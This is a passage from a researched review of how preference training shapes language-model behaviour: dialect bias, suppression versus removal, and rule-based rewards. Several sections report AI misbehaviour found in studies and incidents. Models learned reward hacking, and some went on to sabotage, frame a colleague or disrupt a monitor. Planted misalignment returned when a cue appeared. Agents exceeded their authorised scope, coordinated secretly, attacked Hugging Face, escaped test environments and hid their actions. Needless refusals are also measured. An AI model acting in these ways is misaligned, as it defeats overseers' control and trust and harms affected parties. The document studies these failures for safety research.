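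These results differ in part from those of the earlier study. Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable adjectives with AAE, and neutral ones with SAE. Unlike GPT-3.5, the models that Barnhart and colleagues tested also had unfavourable overt stereotypes. A modest amount of preference training on a small model may therefore fail to produce even the overt improvement that Hofmann and colleagues saw.

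Newer models still show the covert bias, although its size depends on the test. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate matched tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three generally rated the SAE version higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. The effect was moderate for articulateness (about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations) and negligible for determination. It usually grew when the model rated both versions side by side, as it might when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, it grew by about 52% on average.

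Telling the model which dialect each tweet used often made the bias worse in these side-by-side ratings. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier finding that human feedback had improved overt attitudes. But their prompts named a dialect, whereas those of Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, so a model could have learned to speak well of African Americans and still rate a tweet labelled as AAE low for sophistication.

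Ten open-weight models showed a smaller bias in housing judgements. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used 260 matched sentences and described the speaker as a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. Across the three roles, negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after AAE than after SAE. The bias appeared in nine of the ten models for neighbours and in all ten for roommates, but was weak for tenants.

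Abdullah and Orji found that dialect changed the scores only modestly more than trivial differences did, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Scores for some opposites also rose together, such as "dirty" and "clean" for roommates. African American English was the hardest of the four tested varieties of English for the models to predict, so some of the effect may come from unfamiliar text. Hofmann and colleagues had tested whether the stereotypes came from a general bias against dialects or against any departure from standard English, and concluded that this could not adequately explain them.

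Both retests show that the bias persists after current training as a whole, but neither compared models before and after preference training, so they can't show how much raters contributed. Kondapally and colleagues targeted the bias directly by training Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the SAE version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two scores shrank for about half the traits but grew for several others. The improvements did not carry over consistently to side-by-side ratings.

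### Cheating on coding tasks

A model can also learn a bad behaviour in one part of training when the preference feedback in another part covers that behaviour poorly. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the developer wanted, such as getting credit for a program that does not work. The researchers told models about ways to cheat, then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where those cheats would succeed.

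The models learned to cheat, and they also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. They cooperated with malicious actors, attempted sabotage and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training rewarded only the cheating, and the other misbehaviour emerged alongside it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The models behaved well in chat tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. A developer who tested mostly chats could easily miss this. In a hypothetical example, a model never misbehaves in 950 chat tests but misbehaves in 30% of 50 agentic tests. Its overall misbehaviour rate is 1.5%, which may look minor, but the model would be unsafe to use as an agent.

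Using more varied RLHF prompts was an effective remedy, which is some of the best evidence that preference feedback can reduce misbehaviour in agents if it covers enough kinds of situation. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating on these tasks is acceptable. The model may still learn to cheat, but cheating no longer implies that it is the kind of assistant that breaks rules.

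The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the wider misalignment with open models and public training tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The researchers trained two OLMo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had post-trained before release. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In another, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the cheats, and the prompt did not mention the cheats.

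The table shows runs without a KL penalty in which the models learned to cheat. The runs with a prompt are among the most misaligned of their kind.

| Model | How it learned about the cheats | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| OLMo 3 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
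| OLMo 3 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| OLMo 3 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| OLMo 3 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| OLMo 3 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Cheating spread to other misbehaviour, but unevenly. One test, in which the model could frame a colleague, accounts for most of the average rate of misbehaviour in five of the seven runs. The two GPT-OSS models did not learn to cheat from the documents alone. Cheating also may not be the only cause of the higher rates. The documents alone made OLMo 3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which did not happen in Anthropic's experiment. The first run of OLMo 3 7B had the highest rate of framing a colleague, but a version trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled also became slightly more misaligned.

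Golechha and colleagues did not train their models with RLHF on chat prompts after the cheating. Their work is therefore a partial replication of how the misalignment arises, and it does not show whether chat feedback would have hidden the misalignment in these models or whether more varied feedback would have removed it.

In another 2026 experiment, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat often without becoming broadly misaligned. The experiment used a more varied set of coding tasks and let the models discover the cheats themselves, without documents. The models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, especially those that resembled the training. But they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except for one that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed even before the training.

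Both models could become more widely misaligned, since they did so after supervised training on examples of bad behaviour. The researchers' best guess is that reinforcement learning taught them specific tricks without changing their general character, but they acknowledge that the training may have been too short or too narrow. The three sets of experiments used different models, tasks and ways of introducing the cheats, so it is unclear which difference matters. Still, given their results, it is unsafe to assume that every model that learns to cheat will also become deceptive or destructive.

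### Misbehaviour tied to a cue

Tests can also miss misalignment if their prompts look nothing like the training that caused it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused bad behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by training them on insecure code. Such training can make a model give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

The researchers tried to correct the models with up to 10,000 examples of good replies to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. The models could then pass the standard misalignment tests, in which users ask general questions such as how to make money quickly. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the original coding task, the models gave misaligned answers again.

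Mixing good and bad examples in a single training set had a similar effect. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to the same general questions, with and without the code-like format. The rates without the format are upper limits.

| Share of insecure code in training | Model | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
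| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A cue can be an everyday subject, such as fish. Dubiński and colleagues trained another set of models on recipes that were harmful only if they contained fish. After training on data that included 20% harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

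Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. It prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts, but the inoculation prompt itself, or harmless prompts of a similar form, could later bring the misalignment back. The problem was smaller but remained when models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. These conditions are closer to Anthropic's reinforcement learning, so the method may work better there than in most of these experiments.

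The researchers planted the behaviour, so their results do not show how often a commercial model develops something similar by accident. Their corrective training was supervised fine-tuning on good replies. Preference feedback could work better or worse, but it would have the same difficulty if none of its prompts contained the cue.

### Agents that exceeded their authorised scope in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the hack lasted several days and the agents coordinated it on "a shared unsanctioned message board".

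OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report, says the agents that began communicating had accidentally received an impossible task. Many agents acknowledged in their messages that the attack was outside the scope of the test, but all but a few of them took part anyway.

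Accounts of the agents' aim differ somewhat. OpenAI had reported that they were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR later found that they were trying to trick an automated evaluation system into accepting their answers, and that the attack became part of their research into how to exploit that system, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). In both accounts, the agents were trying to succeed at a test by means its designers had not allowed. OpenAI also said that agents had cheated in tests unrelated to cybersecurity, including ones that involved a protein database and a spreadsheet, Newsbeast reports.

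The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed no specific cases of the model lying, but were not confident that they would have detected them. Undetected lies probably affect the counts of messages and participants less than the conclusions about what the agents wanted.

Before the attack, in May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. According to The Decoder, the incidents included escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide what the agent had done. Anthropic also reported that some agents had escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks.

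Preference feedback didn't prevent these incidents, but it may not have caused them either. The agents might have behaved worse without it, or the feedback might never have covered this kind of work. Raters might also have rewarded persistence in ordinary tasks, and persistence could become dangerous when a task is impossible. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, so ignorance of the limit probably doesn't explain their conduct. A model can learn from raters to describe a limit correctly but still cross it when a task reward favours doing so.

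Task rewards can produce this kind of misbehaviour without any preference feedback. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks such as processing jobs with a limited allowance for an outside service. The instructions stated the limits, and the model could always complete the task within them, but breaking them earned a higher reward. After training in which only a quarter of the tasks contained this conflict, the model broke the rules and gained extra reward in 97.9% of attempts at one of these tasks.

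Shen then subtracted a penalty λ from the reward whenever the model broke a rule. In theory, following the rules becomes the best strategy once

λ > V(best violation) − V(best compliant attempt)

where V is the value of the task reward. On 32 new tasks in which the evidence changed as the work went on, the model completed 89.1% safely with this penalty in training, compared with 53.1% without it. The penalty depended on a complete record of the model's actions. A rater who saw only the finished work could not have applied it reliably, because extra calls to the outside service might simply have made the result look better.

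Shen's model was small and the tasks were artificial, so the experiment shows only a possible cause of the 2026 incidents. As of September 2026, no published account isolates the effect of preference feedback on those incidents. METR wants independent investigators to trace serious incidents to their origins in training, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data. Investigators could then give the same agentic tasks to versions of a model from before and after preference training, and measure how often each version exceeds its authority.

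## Whether the behaviour is removed or only suppressed

Counting how often a behaviour appears does not show whether preference training has removed it or only suppressed it. Researchers can instead check whether the parts of the network that produced the behaviour have changed. They can also train the model on something unrelated and see whether the behaviour returns, or train it a little towards the behaviour and measure how quickly it comes back.

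The last of these tests needs a comparison with a model that never flattered people, because any model would learn to flatter if given enough examples. If a model trained to stop flattering relearns the behaviour faster than the comparison model learns it, the training probably didn't remove it completely.

### What training changed inside GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared the inside of GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, before and after DPO made it less toxic. The model has 24 layers, which pass along a list of 1,024 numbers representing the text so far. Each layer adds its own output to the list. Much of that output comes from 4,096 units called neurons:

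output = Σ mᵢ · vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the list of numbers. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector v, which it adds to the list. The function f turns the match between x and k into an activation m, which is close to zero when they do not match. Many value vectors make particular words more likely, so a high activation pushes the model towards those words.

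To find the neurons in GPT-2 that promote toxic language, Lee and colleagues trained a probe of the model's internal activity on about 562,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They then picked the 128 value vectors most closely aligned with the probe's toxic direction. One of these vectors promoted the words "idiots", "stupid" and "smug". On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting a single toxic value vector in the last layer lowered the score to 0.305, which is good evidence that these vectors contribute to toxic output.

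The researchers then ran DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, GPT-2 wrote one continuation normally and the other while steered towards toxicity. No person rated the pairs, so the experiment shows what DPO does with a clean preference against toxicity. The toxicity score fell to 0.208.

Almost nothing in the network had moved. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means the same direction, and the toxic value vectors were effectively unchanged. But they were much less active. Tiny changes across many earlier neurons had added up to an offset δ:

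x after training ≈ x before training + δ

The offset moved x away from the regions that activate the toxic neurons. Suppose that one of these neurons adds 1.5 to the log-odds of an insult for each unit of activation. At an activation of 0.8, the neuron multiplies the odds of the insult by 3.3. If the offset reduces the activation to 0.1, the neuron multiplies the odds by only 1.2, although its value vector is unchanged. When Lee and colleagues made the toxic neurons easier to activate, toxicity returned to its original level, which confirmed that the neurons still worked.

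The researchers suspect the KL penalty explains why the changes were so small and widely spread, since an offset makes the text less toxic while changing little else.

### Later accounts of the same change

Lower activation of toxic neurons explains only part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Lee co-authored, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 and 17% in Mistral 7B, but only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

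The rest came from small shifts in activation across all the neurons of this type. Slightly more than half of them pushed less in the toxic direction after training and the others pushed more, for a net reduction. Some of the shifts that helped were in neurons that point away from toxicity and became more active. When the researchers copied only the helpful shifts into the original models, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in Llama and Gemma.

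This corrects the explanation of how DPO avoids toxic text, but it supports the finding that the parts of the model that produce such text stay in place. In all four models, the value vectors before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Yang, Sondej and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disruption anywhere in the network could bring them back. They did not test that prediction, since their experiments measured how toxicity fell. Their method also treats toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pushed towards one kind of toxicity and away from another, and the neurons no longer fell into clear groups.

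*MetaSteer* (2026) similarly approximates the effect of DPO as adding one fixed direction to the model's internal state. Preference training can also change how a model internally evaluates its options. *The Value Axis* (2026) examines a direction in a model's activity that indicates whether the model is on the right track. After 50 models were each trained with DPO to prefer a particular word, this direction ranked the preferred word highest more often in 44 of them, with an average rise of 15 percentage points. However, strengthening the direction's signal on a word in the prompt did not make the model choose that word more often, so the signal may reflect a preference without causing it.

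Some internal changes may have little to do with the behaviour the developer cares about. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on to increase reward by turning a model's internal features up or down. It relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting rather than for concepts such as honesty. If full preference training works the same way, a model could score higher while its internal handling of honesty changes little.

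### How far into a reply the training reaches

Safety training may also change the beginning of a reply much more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the released chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They used written harmful answers to 330 requests. At each position k in an answer y, they gave both versions the same preceding text and calculated the KL divergence between their predictions of the next token:

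KL(π_chat(· | x, y before k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y before k))

For both models, the divergence was significantly larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

The chat models' refusals also began much the same way each time. Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests. Qi and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that reinforcement learning scores only the replies a model produces. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes the later part of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises that part. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar gap, because people rarely write examples that start to comply and then refuse. Both models had received both kinds of training, so the measurement doesn't isolate the effect of preference feedback.

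Preference training can be made less shallow than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of DPO suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as much as standard DPO in total, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens.

Models may also recognise harm deep into a reply, where safety training has barely changed what they write. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), harmful and harmless replies become easier to tell apart from a model's internal activity as the reply goes on, at least when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activity there.

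### Return after further training

Internal measurements can't show how likely a behaviour is to come back, so in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted two behaviours, suppressed them and then trained the models further. The first was tied to a cue, with the model cheating on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, for example by claiming that a senior researcher had chosen it. The second was the broad misalignment that comes from fine-tuning on insecure code, and it had no cue.

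They compared several ways to suppress these behaviours:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on good replies.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, sampled several replies to each prompt and made those with above-average scores more likely.
- Gradient-ascent unlearning trained the model to make the bad replies less likely.
- PEARL, the researchers' own method, extended GRPO. It cut off saved bad replies partway through and rewarded the model for recovering from that point.

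None of these methods trained on people's comparisons. GRPO is the closest to RLHF, but its reward came from the answer key in the cheating task and from GPT-4o-mini's judgement in the other task. He and colleagues tried examples from two preference datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF, against the behaviour without a cue. They instead used 500 examples written by Claude Opus, which suppressed it better than the same number from either dataset.

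For the cheating model, the exploit rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without the hint but answers with the planted wrong answer when given the hint. In GPT-OSS 20B, planting the behaviour raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. The table shows the rate after suppression and after further training, either on reasoning examples unrelated to the hints or on more examples of cheating.

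| Suppression method | Before further training | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

Unrelated training roughly doubled the cheating under all three methods. Even the highest rate, 12.4%, was less than half that of the original model, which had never trained on cheating but followed the hint on 26.1% of the questions. Whether the behaviour "returned" therefore depends on whether the models are compared with themselves just after suppression or with the original model. After 2,000 cheating examples, two of the three methods left the model cheating more often than the original.

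The results also depend on the model. In the smaller Qwen3 4B, GRPO alone failed completely, leaving an exploit rate of 74.8%, but the unrelated training then lowered it to 5.2%, so ordinary later training can also reduce a bad behaviour. In this model, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL after 2,000 cheating examples, perhaps because its own training examples addressed the hints directly.

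For the behaviour without a cue, GPT-4o-mini judged answers to eight open-ended questions. GPT-OSS 20B showed the planted behaviour in 29.5% of its answers. The next table gives the rate of misaligned answers after suppression and again after more training on insecure code. In these runs, the model had a short round of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO or PEARL. The first row appears to be the original model, with neither the planted behaviour nor the suppression.

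| Model | Before further training | After 2,000 insecure examples | After 18,000 insecure examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

All three suppressed models relearned the behaviour more slowly than the original model learned it. If suppression had only hidden the behaviour, we would expect them to relearn it faster. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the suppressed models had received safety training that the original had not. A better control would give the original model the same safety training before training it on the insecure code. Most of the other methods the researchers tried also slowed relearning, but training the model to recognise its own writing did not. That model reached 14.1% after 2,000 examples and 25.7% after 18,000.

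Unrelated training did not bring the behaviour back. After 6,000 reasoning examples, the rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9% in the model where supervised fine-tuning had suppressed the behaviour, and was below 1% in the GRPO and PEARL models. Small differences between these rates deserve little weight, partly because the paper gives the GRPO model's starting rate as both 3.15% and 0.75%.

### RLHF after a change that weakened refusals

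In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) applied RLHF to models that already misbehaved. They edited the weights of five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so that the models rarely refused harmful requests. They then trained one copy of each edited model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and another with RLHF, which used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and a public reward model.

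| Stage | Average refusal rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 90% | 60–99% |
| After the edit | 6% | 1–12% |
| Edit, then RLHF | 7% | 1–14% |
| Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 45–86% |

RLHF left the models almost as willing to comply with harmful requests as the edit had made them, while supervised fine-tuning largely restored the refusals. The researchers express this as the share of the edit's effect that survives:

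(original rate − final rate) / (original rate − edited rate)

For Llama 3.2 3B after supervised fine-tuning, this is (0.97 − 0.63) / (0.97 − 0.08), or about 38%. The average was 31% for supervised fine-tuning and 98% for RLHF.

Glass and colleagues do not formally compare the two training methods, and they warn against reading this result as a difference between them because the runs used different data and settings. About 0.1% of the supervised examples showed a refusal, so the model could learn from those refusals directly. A similar share of the RLHF data contained refusals, but RLHF used only the prompts. Harmful requests were rare, and a model that refuses 6% of them seldom produces a refusal for the reward model to score highly. A run with many more harmful prompts might have restored the refusals, as PPO did for the supervised model that Janiak and colleagues trained on safety comparisons.

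Further training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, even in SOLAR 10.7B, where supervised fine-tuning brought refusals back to their original level. The models must have regained the behaviour by another route, which the researchers did not trace. Toxic text likewise became rare in GPT-2 even though the parts of the network that produce it remained. Inspecting the part of a network that once controlled a behaviour is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether the model will show that behaviour now.

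The researchers also edited the same models to give shorter answers, which cut the average length from 108 tokens to 61. RLHF preserved this change too, with an average of 59 tokens. After supervised fine-tuning the average was 69, although two of the models lost most of the effect. Glass and colleagues think an edit lasts unless later training works against it. If preference training behaves like an edit, how well its effects last may depend more on the content of later training than on the amount.

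### Whether suppression is enough

The same results support two views of what preference feedback achieves. On the more optimistic view, it has succeeded if the behaviour stays rare in use. Preference feedback shapes what a model tends to do, and nobody should expect it to erase what the model knows. Some of that knowledge is useful, since a model that could not represent insults could not help a moderator find them. By this standard, the offset in GPT-2 is a success, because it made toxic text rarer with little damage to the rest of the model. Supporters of this view can also point out that unrelated training did not revive the behaviour caused by insecure code, and that most suppressed models were slower than the original to relearn it.

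Critics reply that good test results are weak evidence if the model retains the machinery behind the behaviour. Tests cover only some conditions, and the machinery may become active under others, as with the planted behaviours that appeared only when a prompt contained the right cue. Even for familiar prompts, a clean result does not rule out failures. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 tests, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of misbehaviour is about 0.1%. At that rate, ten million similar conversations a day would include 10,000 failures.

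He and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the critics. In one comparison, a model suppressed with GRPO gave misaligned answers 0.25% of the time and a model suppressed with PEARL 0.13%. With 800 answers per test, this is a difference of about one answer, which gave developers no reason to prefer either model. But PEARL's suppression was much more durable. After further training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rates were 3.22% for GRPO and 0.12% for PEARL. PEARL had sampled three times as many replies per prompt, but GRPO with the same number still reached 1.5%.

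How much it matters that a behaviour is only suppressed depends partly on who can train the model next. A company that keeps its weights private can rerun its tests after each update and withdraw a version that fails. Once it publishes the weights, other people will fine-tune the model on data the company never sees, and most of them won't repeat its safety tests, so suppression that was adequate while the weights were private may no longer be enough. In either case, prompts that the company hasn't tested may still bring the behaviour out.

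Researchers could test whether suppressed models relearn a behaviour faster than models that never had it but received the same safety training learn it. If they did, the critics would be right that something important remained. Equal speeds would suggest that the retained machinery has little practical effect. Researchers could also take models with the same test results but different amounts of retained machinery, and record which ones fail on new kinds of prompt or after routine fine-tuning. If the amount of retained machinery did not predict the failures, it would be a poor reason to distrust good test results.

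None of the experiments described here has compared a model whose undesired behaviour was suppressed with people's own judgements to a control model that never had the behaviour. A direct test would plant a behaviour, suppress it with ordinary raters' preferences, and then measure its return against such a control, trained on the same preferences.

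## Replacing open-ended preference with written rules

Developers can put their intentions into the training signal more directly by writing rules and having people or a language model score replies against them. Written rules make judgements more consistent and easier to change, but rules can conflict, miss cases and mean different things to different readers. Most of the methods described here also keep ordinary preference feedback, usually for judging helpfulness.

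Suppose a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and a model produces four replies:

- instructions for an app that breaks into the network
- a short refusal, with an apology and nothing else
- a scolding refusal that calls the user a thief
- an explained refusal, which points out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal

A rater asked only for the best reply has to decide alone how to weigh helpfulness, safety and tone. A rater told to put the user first might even pick the app.

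### Raters who judge one rule at a time

For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues wrote short rules that a rater could understand without any other context. Suppose one rule forbids helping anyone enter a network without permission. A rater applying this rule would mark only the reply that gives instructions as a violation. The three refusals all comply with the rule, so the choice among them depends on ordinary preference comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the researchers averaged the scores for all the rules, put this average and the preference score on a common scale, and added them.

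Training on the preference score alone made raters like Sparrow's replies much more, but also made it break more rules. Adding the rule score reduced violations, and so did training on conversations in which people or a model tried to make it break rules. Doing both produced the lowest violation rate, and raters still strongly preferred the resulting model to the original.

Specific rules also helped raters agree. The researchers collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to provoke the original model, and two raters judged each conversation against each rule. They also judged it against one general rule, which forbade any statement that could be considered harmful. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance:

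α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It was 0.53 for whether the model had broken any specific rule and 0.37 for the general rule, and the 95% intervals did not overlap.

An alpha of 0.53 means that raters still disagreed often. Glaese and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous requirements and partly to raters not knowing enough to check a claim against its evidence. Sparrow failed to improve on some rules, such as those against insults and medical advice, but these are not necessarily the rules raters disagreed about.

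Rule-by-rule labels were also easier for a reward model to learn from. When shown one conversation with a violation and one without, a model that received the rules as input ranked the two conversations correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general safety classifier. With half the data, its accuracy was 81%. The two models were also built differently, so the rules may not account for the whole gap.

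### A model that compares replies against principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced raters' judgements of harm with a model's. It followed Anthropic's study of helpfulness and harmlessness, in which crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive replies. The researchers began with a model trained only on people's choices about helpfulness. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. They then told it to criticise its reply and rewrite it without the harmful content, and the new reply refused the request and explained why.

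The researchers wrote 16 principles for this stage and drew one at random for each rewrite. They collected four successive rewrites per prompt, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on these rewrites and on helpful replies to ordinary requests. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were generally less harmful than the original responses.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produced two replies to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model judged which was better under a principle. Under one principle, the better reply is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", so the feedback model would probably choose the explained refusal over the scolding one. A reward model was then trained on these judgements, and the rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

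The feedback model gave a probability for each reply instead of just choosing one. When it reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the trained model's replies became more extreme. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a score difference of 0.4 points between the two replies, compared with 4.6 for a 99% label.

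People still supplied much of the data. The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, while people made the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, about 43% of the total. People also wrote the principles, 42,496 of the harmful prompts and the worked examples that showed the model what to do. In the version with step-by-step reasoning, the feedback model had already been trained for helpfulness with RLHF.

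Crowdworkers judged the resulting models significantly less harmful than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But for this test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, an instruction that the people who labelled the earlier training data did not have. Human raters given the new instruction might have produced a better model too.

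A reward based on principles can also be over-optimised. A model trained too much on such a reward became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and was much quicker than collecting new labels.

### Rewards for specific features of a reply

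A principle that asks for the less harmful reply leaves the grader to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, gave the grader narrower questions. They broke an example OpenAI policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a reply contains an apology or criticises the user's morals. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the results adjust the usual reward:

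total reward = preference reward + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is a feature of the reply, such as one of these probabilities, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose that refusing has a weight of 1, judgemental language −1.5 and complying −4. With invented preference rewards, three of the wifi replies would score as follows:

| Reply | Preference reward | Rule-based reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 2.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
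| Short refusal | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The preference reward alone would favour the instructions. To find suitable weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write good and bad replies to each prompt, then minimised

max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply))

where R is the total reward. This is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point, as it does throughout the table. The penalty for agreeing with a user's false belief has the same form, with agreement as the feature.

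When the model should refuse a request outright, the policy's ideal reply briefly apologises and says that the model cannot help. A refusal that includes an explanation could lose points for its length or for criticising the request, although Anthropic's researchers wanted that kind of reply. Readers can see that the two companies had different intentions because both wrote them down.

Mu and colleagues compared a model trained only for helpfulness with two that had additional safety training, one based on human labels and the other on rule-based rewards. Members of the research team then judged the replies without knowing which model had written them.

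| Safety training | Replies free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The model with no safety training scores higher on it than the one trained on human labels, so it is a poor guide for a developer who considers a dangerous reply much worse than a needless refusal. On unsafe requests from a public collection of real conversations, an automated check found unsafe content in 4.0% of replies after rule-based training and 0.2% after training on human labels. In this experiment, the rules gave a better balance, but the human labels made the model safer.

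The needless refusals were due partly to the raters' data, which contained too few examples of bad refusals, and not only to poor judgement. The raters had detailed guidelines and months of experience with similar prompts, but the first model trained on their data refused every harmless request in the test set. The researchers had to correct the data before they could make the comparison.

In another experiment, some raters favoured replies that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere, because their instructions were not precise enough. With rule-based rewards, a developer can correct this by adding a statement about the user's location, whereas correcting human labels often means collecting new ones.

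The method used little human safety data. Researchers labelled 518 replies to refine the grader's prompts, although the preference reward still came from human comparisons. The method needs a capable grader. The largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%.

### Rules that the model reasons about

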